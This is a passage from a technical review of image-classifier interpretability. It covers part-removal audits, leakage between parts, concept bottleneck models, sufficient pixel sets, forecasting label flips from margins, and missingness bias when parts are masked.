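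However, such a forecast would seldom predict an error. On 60 correctly classified birds, removing one part changed the label in only 2% of cases, so always forecasting "no change" would have been right 98% of the time. Replacing a part with the same part of the runner-up species changed the label in 14% of cases.

The correlation of 0.94 was also measured under favourable conditions. Tomczyk and colleagues removed the part's tokens inside the model and kept the original division into parts. Replacing the pixels instead gave 0.90. In practice, the system receives an edited photograph and has to find the object and its parts again. When the researchers reran this step after each edit, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62 on a set of correctly classified pictures, partly because the crop around the bird moved in 42% of the edits. The 0.62 figure is more relevant for testing a complete system.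 An otherwise identical model with full attention did far worse, dropping from 0.37 to 0.06. This comparison also shows that the leakage comes from attention rather than the choice of parts.

Isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same model with full attention. It also adds computing time, mostly for finding the object and its parts. The larger version needs 3.5 times as much computation as an ordinary pass through its network. The smaller version needs about 33 times as much as a pass through its own network, because it finds the parts with the same large networks as the larger version.

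It is less clear whether people benefit. In a pilot study, 33 people used explanations from IsoPartFormer, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method. In one task, they saw four explanations for different species and picked the one for the true species. They were right in 43.4% of trials with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. Guessing would give 25%. IsoPartFormer's lead was statistically significant only over PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02, without correction for multiple comparisons). Participants' choices also matched the model's prediction most often with IsoPartFormer, in 51.5% of trials. In a second task, they judged from one explanation whether the model was right. Grad-CAM did best, with a balanced accuracy of 64.6%. IsoPartFormer reached 53.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Neither task required participants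 to judge what would happen if a part were missing.

### Leakage between parts of the same object

Much earlier work on leakage concerned backgrounds, such as recognising a cow by its pasture. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) studies leakage within the object. In language, metonymy means referring to a thing by something closely associated with it. The paper uses the word for features of one part that carry information about the whole object.

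The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to predict attributes, such as bill shape, from the features of a single part. Part specificity is the difference in average precision between predicting an attribute from the right part and from the wrong parts. A low value could mean leakage from other parts, or it could mean that the attributes really go together, as when a bird's head and wings have the same colour. To tell these apart, the researchers computed the features in two ways. In late masking, the whole picture passes through the network, and only the tokens at the part's position are then kept. In early masking, attention never crosses the part's outline, so only real correlations remain.

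| Part specificity, selected networks | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Across the seven networks that allowed both measurements, early masking raised specificity by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7 on birds and 4 to 15 on faces. The increase was smaller for birds, probably because the colours of a bird's parts are strongly correlated. With late masking, features from the wrong part of a face were nearly as informative as those from the right one.

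This is evidence about what the networks represent. The isolation audit comes closer to testing what they use, because it measures the effect on the classifier's own decisions.

Aniraj and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where a model may detect a disease from a drainage tube instead of the diseased tissue. They measured how often the region that best predicted a finding overlapped with the area radiologists had outlined. This is a lenient test, because any overlap counted. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays, the rate rose from 53% with late masking to 62% with early masking. They also tested a two-stage model, which first finds the parts and then processes each one separately. With both stages trained together, it reached 76%, compared with 58% for a single-stage model, but the second stage roughly doubles the computation.

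### Does "tail colour" come from the tail?

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features, such as "black bill" or "striped wing", and then predicts the class from those features alone. If the tail is missing, the tail features should change, and one can calculate how that affects the predicted class. This forecast works only if the model predicts the tail features from the tail itself.

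*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) found that the evidence for a part often comes from elsewhere in the image. The researchers blacked out either the part a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured the change in the concept's predicted probability. On CUB, covering the right part changed the probability by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the prediction for tail colour stayed the same with the tail covered, and the researchers explain that such models infer the tail's colour from the body or head. CUB marks each part with only a point, so imprecise masks may have blurred the difference. On everyday scenes with boxes around the objects, the gap was larger, at 0.144 against 0.095. Three newer kinds of bottleneck model had almost no gap on CUB.

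High accuracy on the concepts does not rule this out. If every black-headed bird in the training set has a black tail, a model that uses only the head can predict tail colour perfectly. Raman and colleagues proved a general version of this and found that models trained on more varied combinations of concepts were less affected by changes elsewhere in the picture.

The problem persists in later models and is not confined to transformers. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six bottleneck models, all built on the convolutional network ResNet50. Five of the six predicted CUB's concepts with 95 or 96% accuracy, yet only 26 to 40% of the positive values in their Grad-CAM heat maps fell inside the region that the concept describes. On PASCAL-Part the share was 6 to 7%. Low shares are partly due to the parts' small size, since a heat map spread evenly over the picture would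 score no more than the part's share of the area. The shares also depend on the heat-map method, and another method gave 53 to 68% on CUB.

The same benchmark includes an editing test that uses synthetic birds with one attribute swapped for another, and so doesn't need heat maps. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and the absence of the old one in 50 to 61%. Alshami and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise which concepts belong to which species.

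The training labels contribute to this. Many CUB models learn from labels that are the same for every bird of a species, so anything that identifies the species also predicts all its concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that models trained this way concentrate their activity on the head, while models trained on labels for each picture spread it more evenly over the body. With species labels, a concept's activity peaked nearer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute 51.9% of the time, which is close to chance. With individual labels, the rate was only 56.9%.

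Even if a concept's activity peaks on the right part, the evidence may not come from that part, because the features there may have come from elsewhere. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a bottleneck model with outlines of the parts and three extra objectives. Two of these push a concept's activity into the right region. The third trains the concept's score to fall when its own part is removed and to stay the same after a control edit of similar size elsewhere on the object. Leaving out the third objective changed the location score by at most about one point on six datasets. But removing a concept's part then lowered its score by an average of only 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 to 3.26 with all three objectives.

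### How deep in the network a cue can still be withdrawn

If information spreads from layer to layer, there should be a depth beyond which changing the activity at a cue's position no longer undoes the cue's effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, looked for it by running a network twice, on a picture $x$ and on a copy $x^{\setminus q}$ without the cue $q$. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activity at the cue's position in the first run with the activity from the second, and let the network finish. The withdrawability at layer $l$ is

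$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})},$$

where $c$ is the class predicted for the original picture and $z_c^{(l)}$ is its logit after the replacement. A value of 1 means that the replacement has the same effect as removing the cue from the picture. A value of 0 means that it has no effect. The researchers also measured how much of the difference between the two runs still lay at the cue's position.

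In 80 to 89% of cases, the difference spread out before withdrawability collapsed. In 86 to 93%, withdrawability eventually fell below a threshold and stayed there for several layers, which Wang and Lu call lock-in. Lock-in began at a median of 57 to 66% of the way through the network, or around the seventh layer of a 12-layer transformer. The results were similar for ResNet-50.

The main tests use backgrounds and co-occurring objects, not parts. One dataset pairs birds with land or water, and the other pairs cars with a street scene and an extra object. Lock-in for a beak could come earlier or later, since a beak covers far fewer patches than a background. The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, refers to removal inside the network after earlier layers have processed the cue, whereas a cue missing from the photograph never enters the network.

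A part may matter even if switching off activity at its position in a late layer barely changes the score, because its influence may already have spread to other positions.

### What to do when the audit fails

An explanation that fails the audit can't be used for forecasts, but the classifier may still be predictable. The first step is to go back to removing parts from the image, with control edits for comparison, and to run the complete system each time, including any step that crops the image or finds the parts.

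The tester can also find out where the evidence credited to the beak comes from by removing the other parts singly and in groups, then the background, and seeing when that evidence disappears. Tomczyk and colleagues trained the model by Zhu and colleagues on a larger network and then encoded only the background of each bird photograph. The model still named the species correctly in 90.0% of pictures, compared with 9.3% when it received only the foreground. The larger network holds its evidence for the species in the background tokens, and in normal use attention passes it to the foreground tokens. The explanation therefore attributes evidence from the background to the bird, and a forecast based on that explanation would concern the wrong pixels.

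If the work requires internal activity, the tester should either block attention between parts from the first layer onward, or intervene in early layers and check that withdrawability is still high there.

If the classifier can be retrained, a reasonable first attempt is to retrain its last layers with isolated regions, which takes little compute. This brought PDiscoFormer back to 85.1% on CUB but did little for ProtoViT. For a bottleneck model, part outlines on a small share of the training pictures may be enough. With outlines and concept labels on only 5% of them, Yan and colleagues located concepts better than all twelve rival methods. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) ties each attribute to a single part, and recovered about three-quarters of the achievable pointing accuracy with part locations for well under 1% of the training set. Both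 results concern location, so the retrained model still has to pass the removal test before anyone bases a forecast on it.

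## Turning part dependence into a forecast of errors

To turn a part effect into a forecast, the tester compares it with the margin of the whole picture. Let $m(x)$ be that margin and $d_A(x)$ the part effect of part $A$. By definition, the picture without the part, $x^{\setminus A}$, has the margin

$$m(x^{\setminus A}) = m(x) - d_A(x).$$

A correct answer becomes wrong when this value falls below zero, so removing the part causes a flip exactly when $d_A(x) > m(x)$.

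The tester can get the margin by running the network once on the unedited picture. Measuring the part effect directly means running the network on the edited picture, and that run already shows whether the label flips. To forecast the flip, the tester therefore has to estimate the part effect from something else, such as other pictures of dogs or smaller edits to the same picture.

### Rivals can gain when a part goes

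A fall in the correct class's logit is only half of the part effect. If $r(x)$ is the highest logit of any other class, then

$$d_A(x) = \big[z_y(x) - z_y(x^{\setminus A})\big] + \big[r(x^{\setminus A}) - r(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the drop in the correct class's logit, and the second is the rise in the best rival's. In an invented example, a picture of a colobus monkey has a margin of 2.0 over "guenon", another monkey. Covering the muzzle lowers the colobus logit by 0.8 and raises the guenon logit by 1.4. The part effect is 2.2, which exceeds the margin, so the label flips even though the colobus logit fell by less than half the margin. A rival's logit can rise when the part was evidence against that class, or when the fill resembles a feature of it.

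The monkeys come from a real case in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A ResNet50 changed its prediction from colobus to guenon when the researchers masked a set of pixels around the muzzle, and they conclude that the network uses the muzzle to tell the two apart. They do not give the logits, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from a lower colobus logit and how much from a higher guenon logit. Probabilities would not settle this because they must sum to 1, which means the probability of guenon can rise simply because the colobus logit has fallen.

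### A corgi without its nose, eyes and mouth

The numbers in this example are invented. A network labels a photograph of a corgi correctly with a margin of 2.5. The tester removes the nose, eyes and mouth one at a time, then wants to forecast the effect of removing all three together.

| Invented corgi photograph | Margin lost | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Nose removed | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Eyes removed | 0.8 | 1.7 |
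| Mouth removed | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| All three removed, forecast by adding | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| All three removed, true result | 3.4 | −0.9 |

The sum of the three losses predicts that the network will only just keep the correct label. But the network misclassifies the image, because the nose and the eyes can each compensate when the other is missing, so removing one part at a time understates the effect of removing both.

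An interaction is the difference between the joint loss and the sum of the single losses. For two parts $i$ and $j$, it is $I_{ij} = d_{ij} - d_i - d_j$, where $d_{ij}$ is the loss when both are removed. If removing the nose and eyes together lowers the margin by 2.8, their interaction is 1.0, and adding it to the forecast gives the correct loss of 3.4. Removing only this pair would have warned the tester, since that already lowers the margin to −0.3. Measuring each part alone and each pair takes 15 edited pictures for five parts and 55 for ten, far fewer than the 1,024 combinations of ten parts. These measurements would still miss interactions among three or more parts.

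Adding the losses from single parts can also overestimate the combined loss. Suppose the network responds to a nose and mouth together, so removing either one breaks the pattern and lowers the margin by 2.0. Removing both lowers it by only 2.2, because breaking the pattern already removed most of its contribution. The single losses add up to 4.0, which would predict an error, but the corgi keeps its label with a margin of 0.3.

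Even without any interaction, adding up margins can fail, because the best rival may change. Suppose the margin of 2.5 is the lead over a similar breed, and "red fox" is 4.0 behind the corgi. Each removal brings the fox 1.5 closer. After any single removal the fox is still 2.5 behind, further back than the similar breed, so it has no influence on the part effects. After three removals it is 0.5 ahead. To catch this, the tester should forecast every class's logit separately,

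$$\hat z_k = z_k(x) - \sum_{i \in S}\big(z_k(x) - z_k(x^{\setminus i})\big),$$

where $S$ is the group of removed parts, and only then see which class comes out on top.

A single-part measurement is therefore a good basis for forecasting errors when only that part is missing. When several parts are missing, the forecast is reliable only to the extent that the parts contribute independently.

### How well adding works in real networks

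Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this assumption directly in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They divided pictures into a grid and selected every second square in every second row, which covers about a quarter of the picture. They replaced each selected square with its average colour, one at a time, and added up the drops in the logit. Then they replaced all the selected squares at once and compared the resulting drop with that sum.

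Masking several squares of an image together changes BagNet's class score by exactly the sum of their separate effects, as long as the gaps between the squares are wider than the patches it analyses. Because BagNet averages its patch scores, five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, showed few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

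These results are less reassuring for faces, because a dog's eyes and nose are often less than 30 pixels apart in a picture 224 pixels wide. The researchers also measured correlation, which would be perfect even if the joint loss were always twice the sum of the separate losses. A forecast of flips depends on the size of the loss, so a tester who adds separate losses should also check that their sum is close to the joint loss.

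An alternative is to hide many regions at once from the start. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) divides a picture into 256 patches, hides about half of them at random, records the logit, and repeats this with many masks. It then fits an additive model with one fixed effect per patch. Each effect is an average over cases where the other patches are visible and cases where they are hidden.

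For the invented corgi, hiding each part independently half the time would give the nose an effect of 1.5, halfway between its effect with the eyes visible (1.0) and with them hidden (2.0). The eyes would get 1.3 and the mouth 0.6. These effects add up to 3.4, the true loss when all three parts are hidden, so random joint removals suit forecasts about heavy occlusion. Single removals suit forecasts about one missing part, because random joint removals overstate the loss from hiding the nose alone.

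Recording the classifier's response to every combination of parts would make approximation unnecessary, but it would also leave nothing to forecast. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) examined a similar problem with blocks inside a network instead of parts of a picture. Adding or averaging the responses of partly disabled networks failed to recover the full network's logits. A formula that accounts for all interactions recovered them almost perfectly, but this was inevitable because the formula used the responses to every combination of blocks, including the full network.

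### Searching for sufficient sets

A tester can also ask which regions are enough for the label, instead of how much each one contributes. This is the purpose of the sufficient sets that Shitole and colleagues looked for in a grid of 7 by 7 squares. There are more than 8 billion ways to choose ten squares out of 49, so they couldn't try them all. They used beam search, which follows a limited number of promising candidates:

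1. Use a heat map to rate the 49 squares, and start with the 15 highest-rated ones as 15 separate sets.
2. Extend each set by one square in 15 different ways, again choosing the squares with the highest ratings. This gives 225 candidates.
3. Run the network on each candidate with the rest of the picture blacked out, and keep the 15 with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat until sets reach 90% of the confidence of the whole picture, and accept those from which no square can go without the confidence falling below that threshold.

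The search took about 28 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics processor. Ten squares taken straight from a heat map were enough for only about half of the pictures, compared with about 80% for the search. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021), a retrospective on the team's work, reports that about 30% of pictures had more than one sufficient set if two sets could share one square.

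An image classifier should keep its label if at least one sufficient set is still whole. In another invented example, a corgi has two sufficient sets, one with the ears and nose and one with the ears and eyes. The network should keep the label without the nose or without the eyes, but may lose it without both. The ears are a weak point because removing them breaks both sets. Li describes a real picture of a school bus in which a small patch was enough for the label, yet removing that patch did not reduce the network's confidence. A heat map that marked only this patch would have wrongly suggested that the label depended on it.

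Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to the 90% threshold because it doesn't guarantee that the correct class comes first. This is a problem when the classifier is unsure about the whole picture. If it gives "corgi" a probability of 40% on the whole picture, a set that gets 36% for "corgi" passes, even if another class gets 50%. But when its confidence on the whole picture is above about 56%, 90% of that is more than half, so no other class can be ahead. A tester can avoid the problem by also requiring the classifier to give the set the right label.

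The threshold causes a second difficulty when every set is broken. Confidence may drop from 95% to 60%, which is below the threshold but still gives the correct label, so broken sets are a warning that the classifier may err rather than a prediction that it will.

### Can people forecast with sufficient sets?

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether sufficient sets help people anticipate a network's behaviour. For each picture, they made a graph with a few sufficient sets at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each one, they showed the smaller sets left after deleting one square at a time, along with the network's confidence in each.

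Sixty students took part in three groups. One group used the graph, one used Grad-CAM heat maps, and one used I-GOS heat maps. For each of ten pictures, participants saw two versions with different regions covered and chose the one for which they expected the network to be more confident of its original label. They answered first without an explanation and then with one. Guessing would give 5 correct answers out of 10 on average.

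Participants got 8.6 right on average with the graph, compared with 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM (p < 0.0001 for the graph against each heat map). People who used the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those who used heat maps were about equally confident either way. According to Li, participants without an explanation were right 57% of the time, so the heat maps did not help.

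Participants' accuracy depended heavily on how the graph was presented. They could click on a covered picture to highlight the sets in the graph that shared squares with it. Another 40 students used either the graph without this feature or only its top sets, and both groups did significantly worse than those with the full version. Li reports that people using an early version of the graph spent much longer on their answers but did no better, and that the highlighting raised accuracy from 66% to 86%.

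The study is good evidence that a single heat map leaves out information people need for forecasting. It is weaker evidence that people could forecast errors, because participants compared two confidences and never had to say whether a label would change. According to Li, the study focused on pictures with several sufficient sets, where the graph is most useful. The graph also listed measured confidences for many partly covered versions of the same picture, so participants could sometimes find a close match and get the answer from it.

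### Networks that need one set and networks that add up many parts

The choice between forecasting with sets and forecasting with sums depends partly on the network. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar beam search on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and found two kinds of behaviour. A disjunctive network is confident when any one of several small sets of regions is visible, but its confidence falls quickly when that set is incomplete. A compositional network's confidence depends on many regions, and falls a little with each one that is missing.

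The last column of the table counts the reduced sets that kept at least half of the confidence. High numbers indicate compositional behaviour.

| Network | Sufficient sets per picture | Squares per set | Reduced sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T, modern convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
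| Swin-T, transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The sets overlap heavily, because nine sets of eight squares would not otherwise fit into 49. The number of possible subsets doubles with each additional square, so a few pictures with large sets can dominate the average number of reduced sets. Set size can't explain the whole pattern, though, since ConvNeXt-T has smaller sets than the older ResNet50 but 18 times as many reduced sets.

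ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, so a network can be compositional without attention. The researchers traced much of the difference to normalisation, which rescales the activity between layers. Older convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel (the output of one filter) separately. Transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, which rescales the channels together. When the researchers retrained a variant of ConvNeXt-T with batch normalisation, its count fell from 3,090 to 673, and for a variant of Swin-T it fell from 4,276 to 943. They suggest that batch normalisation allows a few very active channels to dominate the result. The ImageNet accuracy of both networks changed by only half a percentage point, so accuracy does not indicate which kind of forecast a network needs.

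In a disjunctive network, removing a single part can have almost no effect until the last intact set of parts breaks, when the label may flip suddenly. The tester should find as many of these sets as possible and forecast an error only when an edit breaks all of them. In a compositional network, the loss builds up gradually, so the tester can add up the part effects and compare the total with the margin. Pictures with small margins are then most at risk of error, even if no single part seems important.

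Jiang and colleagues describe the behaviour behind these recommendations but did not test any forecasts. They stress that the two types are tendencies across thousands of pictures, and that any network may behave either way on a particular picture. The fill also matters, as Swin-T's count dropped from 7,268 with blur to 1,374 with grey.

A network's design can also add redundancy. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCMNet, a classifier that finds broad parts of cars and birds, compares them with typical examples, and combines the results in a weighted sum. Deleting the most active concept from the sum lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points on cars and 42 on birds. But when the researchers masked a rectangle around that concept's region in the image, accuracy held steady for small masks and then declined more gradually than in two rival networks. They attribute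 this to redundancy among PCMNet's parts. Accuracy may also have held up partly because a small rectangle leaves some of a broad part visible. A forecast based on the weighted sum alone would have predicted far too many errors.

### Pixels that are sufficient, necessary or both

Work published in 2025 puts the idea of a sufficient set on a stricter footing. It uses individual pixels instead of squares, and the label instead of a confidence threshold. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* defines the following sets, each as small as possible:

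- A sufficient set gives the original label when everything else is masked.
- A necessary set changes the label when it is masked and everything else stays.
- A complete set does both.

The researchers define a stricter kind of complete set that also reproduces the original confidence. Across three networks and three datasets, sufficient sets covered about 4% of the picture on average, while these stricter sets covered about 53%. A small patch can thus be enough for the label even though about half of the picture influences the network's confidence. The margin also depends on that larger area, which matters for forecasts. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) has since applied the same definitions to medical images.

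If an edit breaks every sufficient set, the remaining pixels cannot give the original label, because any pixels that give that label contain a sufficient set. A tester can therefore forecast a flip with certainty for any classifier, provided that the tester has a full list of the sets and the edit uses the same fill. In practice nobody has the full list. The paper proves that finding such sets exactly is computationally intractable, so its program only approximates them.

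The opposite forecast, that the label survives if one sufficient set remains whole, assumes that the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the picture never undoes the correct label. Image classifiers are not monotonic. In the paper's example, adding a few pixels to a sufficient set changed ResNet50's label from "ladybug" to "eft", a young newt. An intact set is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the label will survive.

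A necessary set is hard to use for forecasting errors from missing parts, even though masking it flips the prediction. The set rarely matches the outline of a part such as a nose or a wheel, and removing a larger region that contains it may not flip the prediction, because the classifier is not monotonic. The tester also has to run the network on the masked picture to find the set, and so already knows that the prediction flips.

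Sufficient sets found in one network poorly predict those in another. Kelly and colleagues compared the highest-ranked set from each of 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The sets covered 5.4% of the picture for EVA Giant, a transformer with a billion parameters, and 23 to 25% for three older Inception networks. The average overlap between the best networks of five families ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. Networks may still share lower-ranked sets, which this comparison would miss. Even so, a tester who replaces a network should measure the parts again before reusing an old forecast.

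In the same study, sets covered an average of 2.6 percentage points more of the picture's area when the network's answer was wrong. Kelly and colleagues suggest using set size as an additional check on an answer. The difference is small compared with the differences between networks, so set size would be weak evidence about any single picture.

### Measuring is not forecasting

Testers can easily mislead themselves with the margin rule. If a tester removes the nose from 1,000 pictures, calculates the part effects and compares them with the margins, the rule will "predict" every flip correctly, because each part effect already includes the result of the edit. Repeating the edit adds no information, since a network normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time.

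A prediction is a forecast only if the network has not yet processed the edited pictures it covers. Forecasting gets harder as the test differs more from the measurements. The table is ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Type of forecast | What the tester has measured | What the forecast is about |
|---|---|---|
| New fill | The nose removed from this picture and replaced with grey | The same picture with the nose blurred or painted over |
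| New image | The nose removed from other pictures | A picture from which nobody has removed the nose |
| New combination | The nose, eyes and mouth removed one at a time | All three removed together |
| Natural absence | Parts removed by editing | Photographs of objects whose part is really hidden or missing |

A new fill should be the easiest case, because the picture, its margin and the missing part all stay the same. It is still not trivial, because changing the fill changed the rankings of bird parts in Lei You's tests on FunnyBirds.

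**New image.** The tester knows the new picture's margin but has to estimate the part effect from other pictures. Using the average effect wastes information. Suppose, in an invented example, that removing the nose costs 1.0 on average in 200 corgi photographs, and that a new photograph has a margin of 1.2. The average suggests that the label will survive. But if the loss was greater than 1.2 in 60 of the 200 photographs, a better forecast is a 30% chance of a flip:

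$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d_A(x_i) > m(x)\big].$$

The sum counts the measured pictures whose part effect exceeded the new picture's margin. The estimate assumes that the new picture resembles the measured ones. The tester can make this assumption more plausible by using only measured pictures with a similar pose and margin, since a nose probably matters more in a portrait than in a picture of the whole dog.

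Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, apply sufficient sets to new pictures. Their program finds the sets in each training picture and translates them into named parts, such as head, wing and beak. Only some of the pictures need part outlines, which the program transfers to similar pictures with an average accuracy of 84% over 158 ImageNet classes. It then selects a short list of part combinations that together cover as many training pictures as possible, and checks how many held-out pictures the list covers.

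High coverage means that the same combinations of parts are sufficient in new pictures, which helps forecast when a label will stay the same despite missing parts. It doesn't show which missing parts cause errors, because the researchers never remove a part and check the label. They also warn that their rules cannot replace the classifier, since the same combination may apply to several classes. A head, wing and beak may be enough for the network to recognise a bee-eater, but many other birds have them too.

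**New combination.** To forecast the effect of removing a new combination of parts, the tester has to assume something about how the parts interact. In the invented corgi example, a wrong assumption reverses the forecast. If the picture is also new, the tester is uncertain about the effect of each part as well as their interactions. The difficulty also depends on the network. With a strongly compositional network, forecasting the effect of a new combination in a familiar picture may be easier than forecasting the effect of a single removal in a new picture.

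When a part is missing naturally, as in a photograph of a dog with its muzzle behind a fence, there is no complete version of the picture, so the tester has neither an original margin nor a part effect to subtract from it. Running the network on the photograph would reveal the answer, so the tester has to forecast without doing that, using a description of the picture, such as the breed, the pose and the visible parts, and whatever they have learned from edited pictures that fit the same description. Real absences also bring other changes. The fence covers more than the muzzle, and a car without wheels is more likely to be in a scrapyard than on a road, so an error may have causes that no measurement of the missing part could reveal.

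## Making images in which one part is missing

What should replace a removed part depends on whether the forecast is about hidden parts or absent ones. To show a part as hidden, the tester covers it with an object such as a ball or a branch. To show it as absent, the tester fills the area with whatever would be visible if the part had never been there. This is usually background for a wheel or tail, but fur or skin for a nose or eye.

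| Fill | Question it answers | What it preserves | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | What if a plain patch hides the part? | All pixels outside the patch | Looks unlike the training pictures and can keep the part's outline |
| Blur | What if the part loses its fine detail? | Colours and rough shapes | Leaves some of the part's evidence in place |
| Noise | What if the part becomes unreadable? | All pixels outside the patch | Adds a texture of its own |
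| Pasted object | What if this particular object hides the part? | All pixels outside the object | The result depends on the object |
| Generated background | What if the part is absent? | Ideally, the rest of the scene | May redraw the part or leave its shadow |
| Instructed image editor | What if the part is absent or different? | The general look of the scene | May change other things or ignore the instruction |
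| Dropped patches | How does the network label the rest with no input from here? | All other patches | Needs a transformer and removes coarse squares |
| Rendered object | What if the part is absent, or hidden in a known way? | Everything the designer keeps fixed | May not carry over to photographs |

### Flat colour, blur and noise

The easiest edit is to cover the part with a patch of a single color, and testers often choose black. *LibraGrad* (2024) lists several problems with black patches. A black patch barely alters a black Labrador's nose, because the region is already dark. A vision transformer can also use a patch's position as working space for its computation, even when the patch is black.

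Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) show in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the shape of a mask can reveal the class if the mask follows the outline of what it covers. A larger, rectangular patch hides the outline but also covers some of the neighbouring parts.

Blurring a part keeps the picture closer to a normal photograph, but it leaves some of the part's information in the image. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a network may depend heavily on a region even if blur or mild noise there doesn't affect it. A blurred nose, for example, is still a dark spot in the middle of a face. If the label doesn't change, the tester has learned only that the network doesn't need the nose's fine detail, not that it doesn't need the nose.

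### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named and measured missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided ImageNet pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They painted the squares black for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

When half of each picture was blacked out in randomly chosen squares, ResNet-50's labels were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton. Scattered black squares do look like a crossword grid. ResNet-50 labelled one picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black, while the transformer labelled it "flatworm" or "sea slug". ResNet-50's labels also changed quickly when the least conspicuous squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter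 of the picture was black, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

The bias can invalidate a measurement of what a network depends on. Jain and colleagues ranked the squares with LIME, a method that hides random groups of squares and estimates a weight for each one. They then removed the highest-ranked squares and counted the flips. On ResNet-50, this caused about as many flips as removing random squares. On the transformer with dropped patches, it caused clearly more. When they repeated LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top squares agreed across colours hardly more than random selections would.

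The crossword results probably overstate the problem for a single missing part. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that removing scattered squares lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first, even though it took away less of what mattered. They attribute this to the maze-like pattern, which a connected region doesn't produce. Jain and colleagues also found less bias with very large squares. A nose or a wheel is one connected region and usually covers far less than half the picture.

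Changing the fill colour helps only a little. Jain and colleagues got similar results with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel. Balasubramanian and Feizi found grey better than black. Blur reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not remove it. Jain and colleagues could also still roughly tell what was in completely blurred pictures.

"Crossword puzzle" is an obvious mistake, but in a classifier with only a few classes, the bias can produce a believable wrong answer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant regions, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The same shift toward "healthy" appeared across the dataset, even when they didn't black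 out the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

To measure the bias, researchers compare how often the network gives each label before and after masking:

$$B = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of whole pictures that the network labels $c$ and $q_c$ is the share after masking. Suppose, in an invented example, that a network labels 50% of whole scans "healthy" and 80% of masked ones. Then $B = 0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx 0.19$. A value of 0 means that the shares have not changed. This can hide errors, since the shares also stay the same if equal numbers of scans switch in each direction. The value can also rise for a good reason. If the tester removes the stripes from every zebra, the network should answer "zebra" less often.

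### Dropping patches and other remedies

The tester drops patches by deleting the tokens for the unwanted region before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and the network receives no fill colour.

Much of the improvement that Jain and colleagues reported comes from the transformer, since ViT-S with black patches also showed much less bias than ResNet-50. Dropping the patches reduced the bias further. When they removed whole objects, in this case people, from 21,634 everyday photographs, predictions about the other objects changed less for a transformer with dropped patches than for a ResNet-50 with black boxes.

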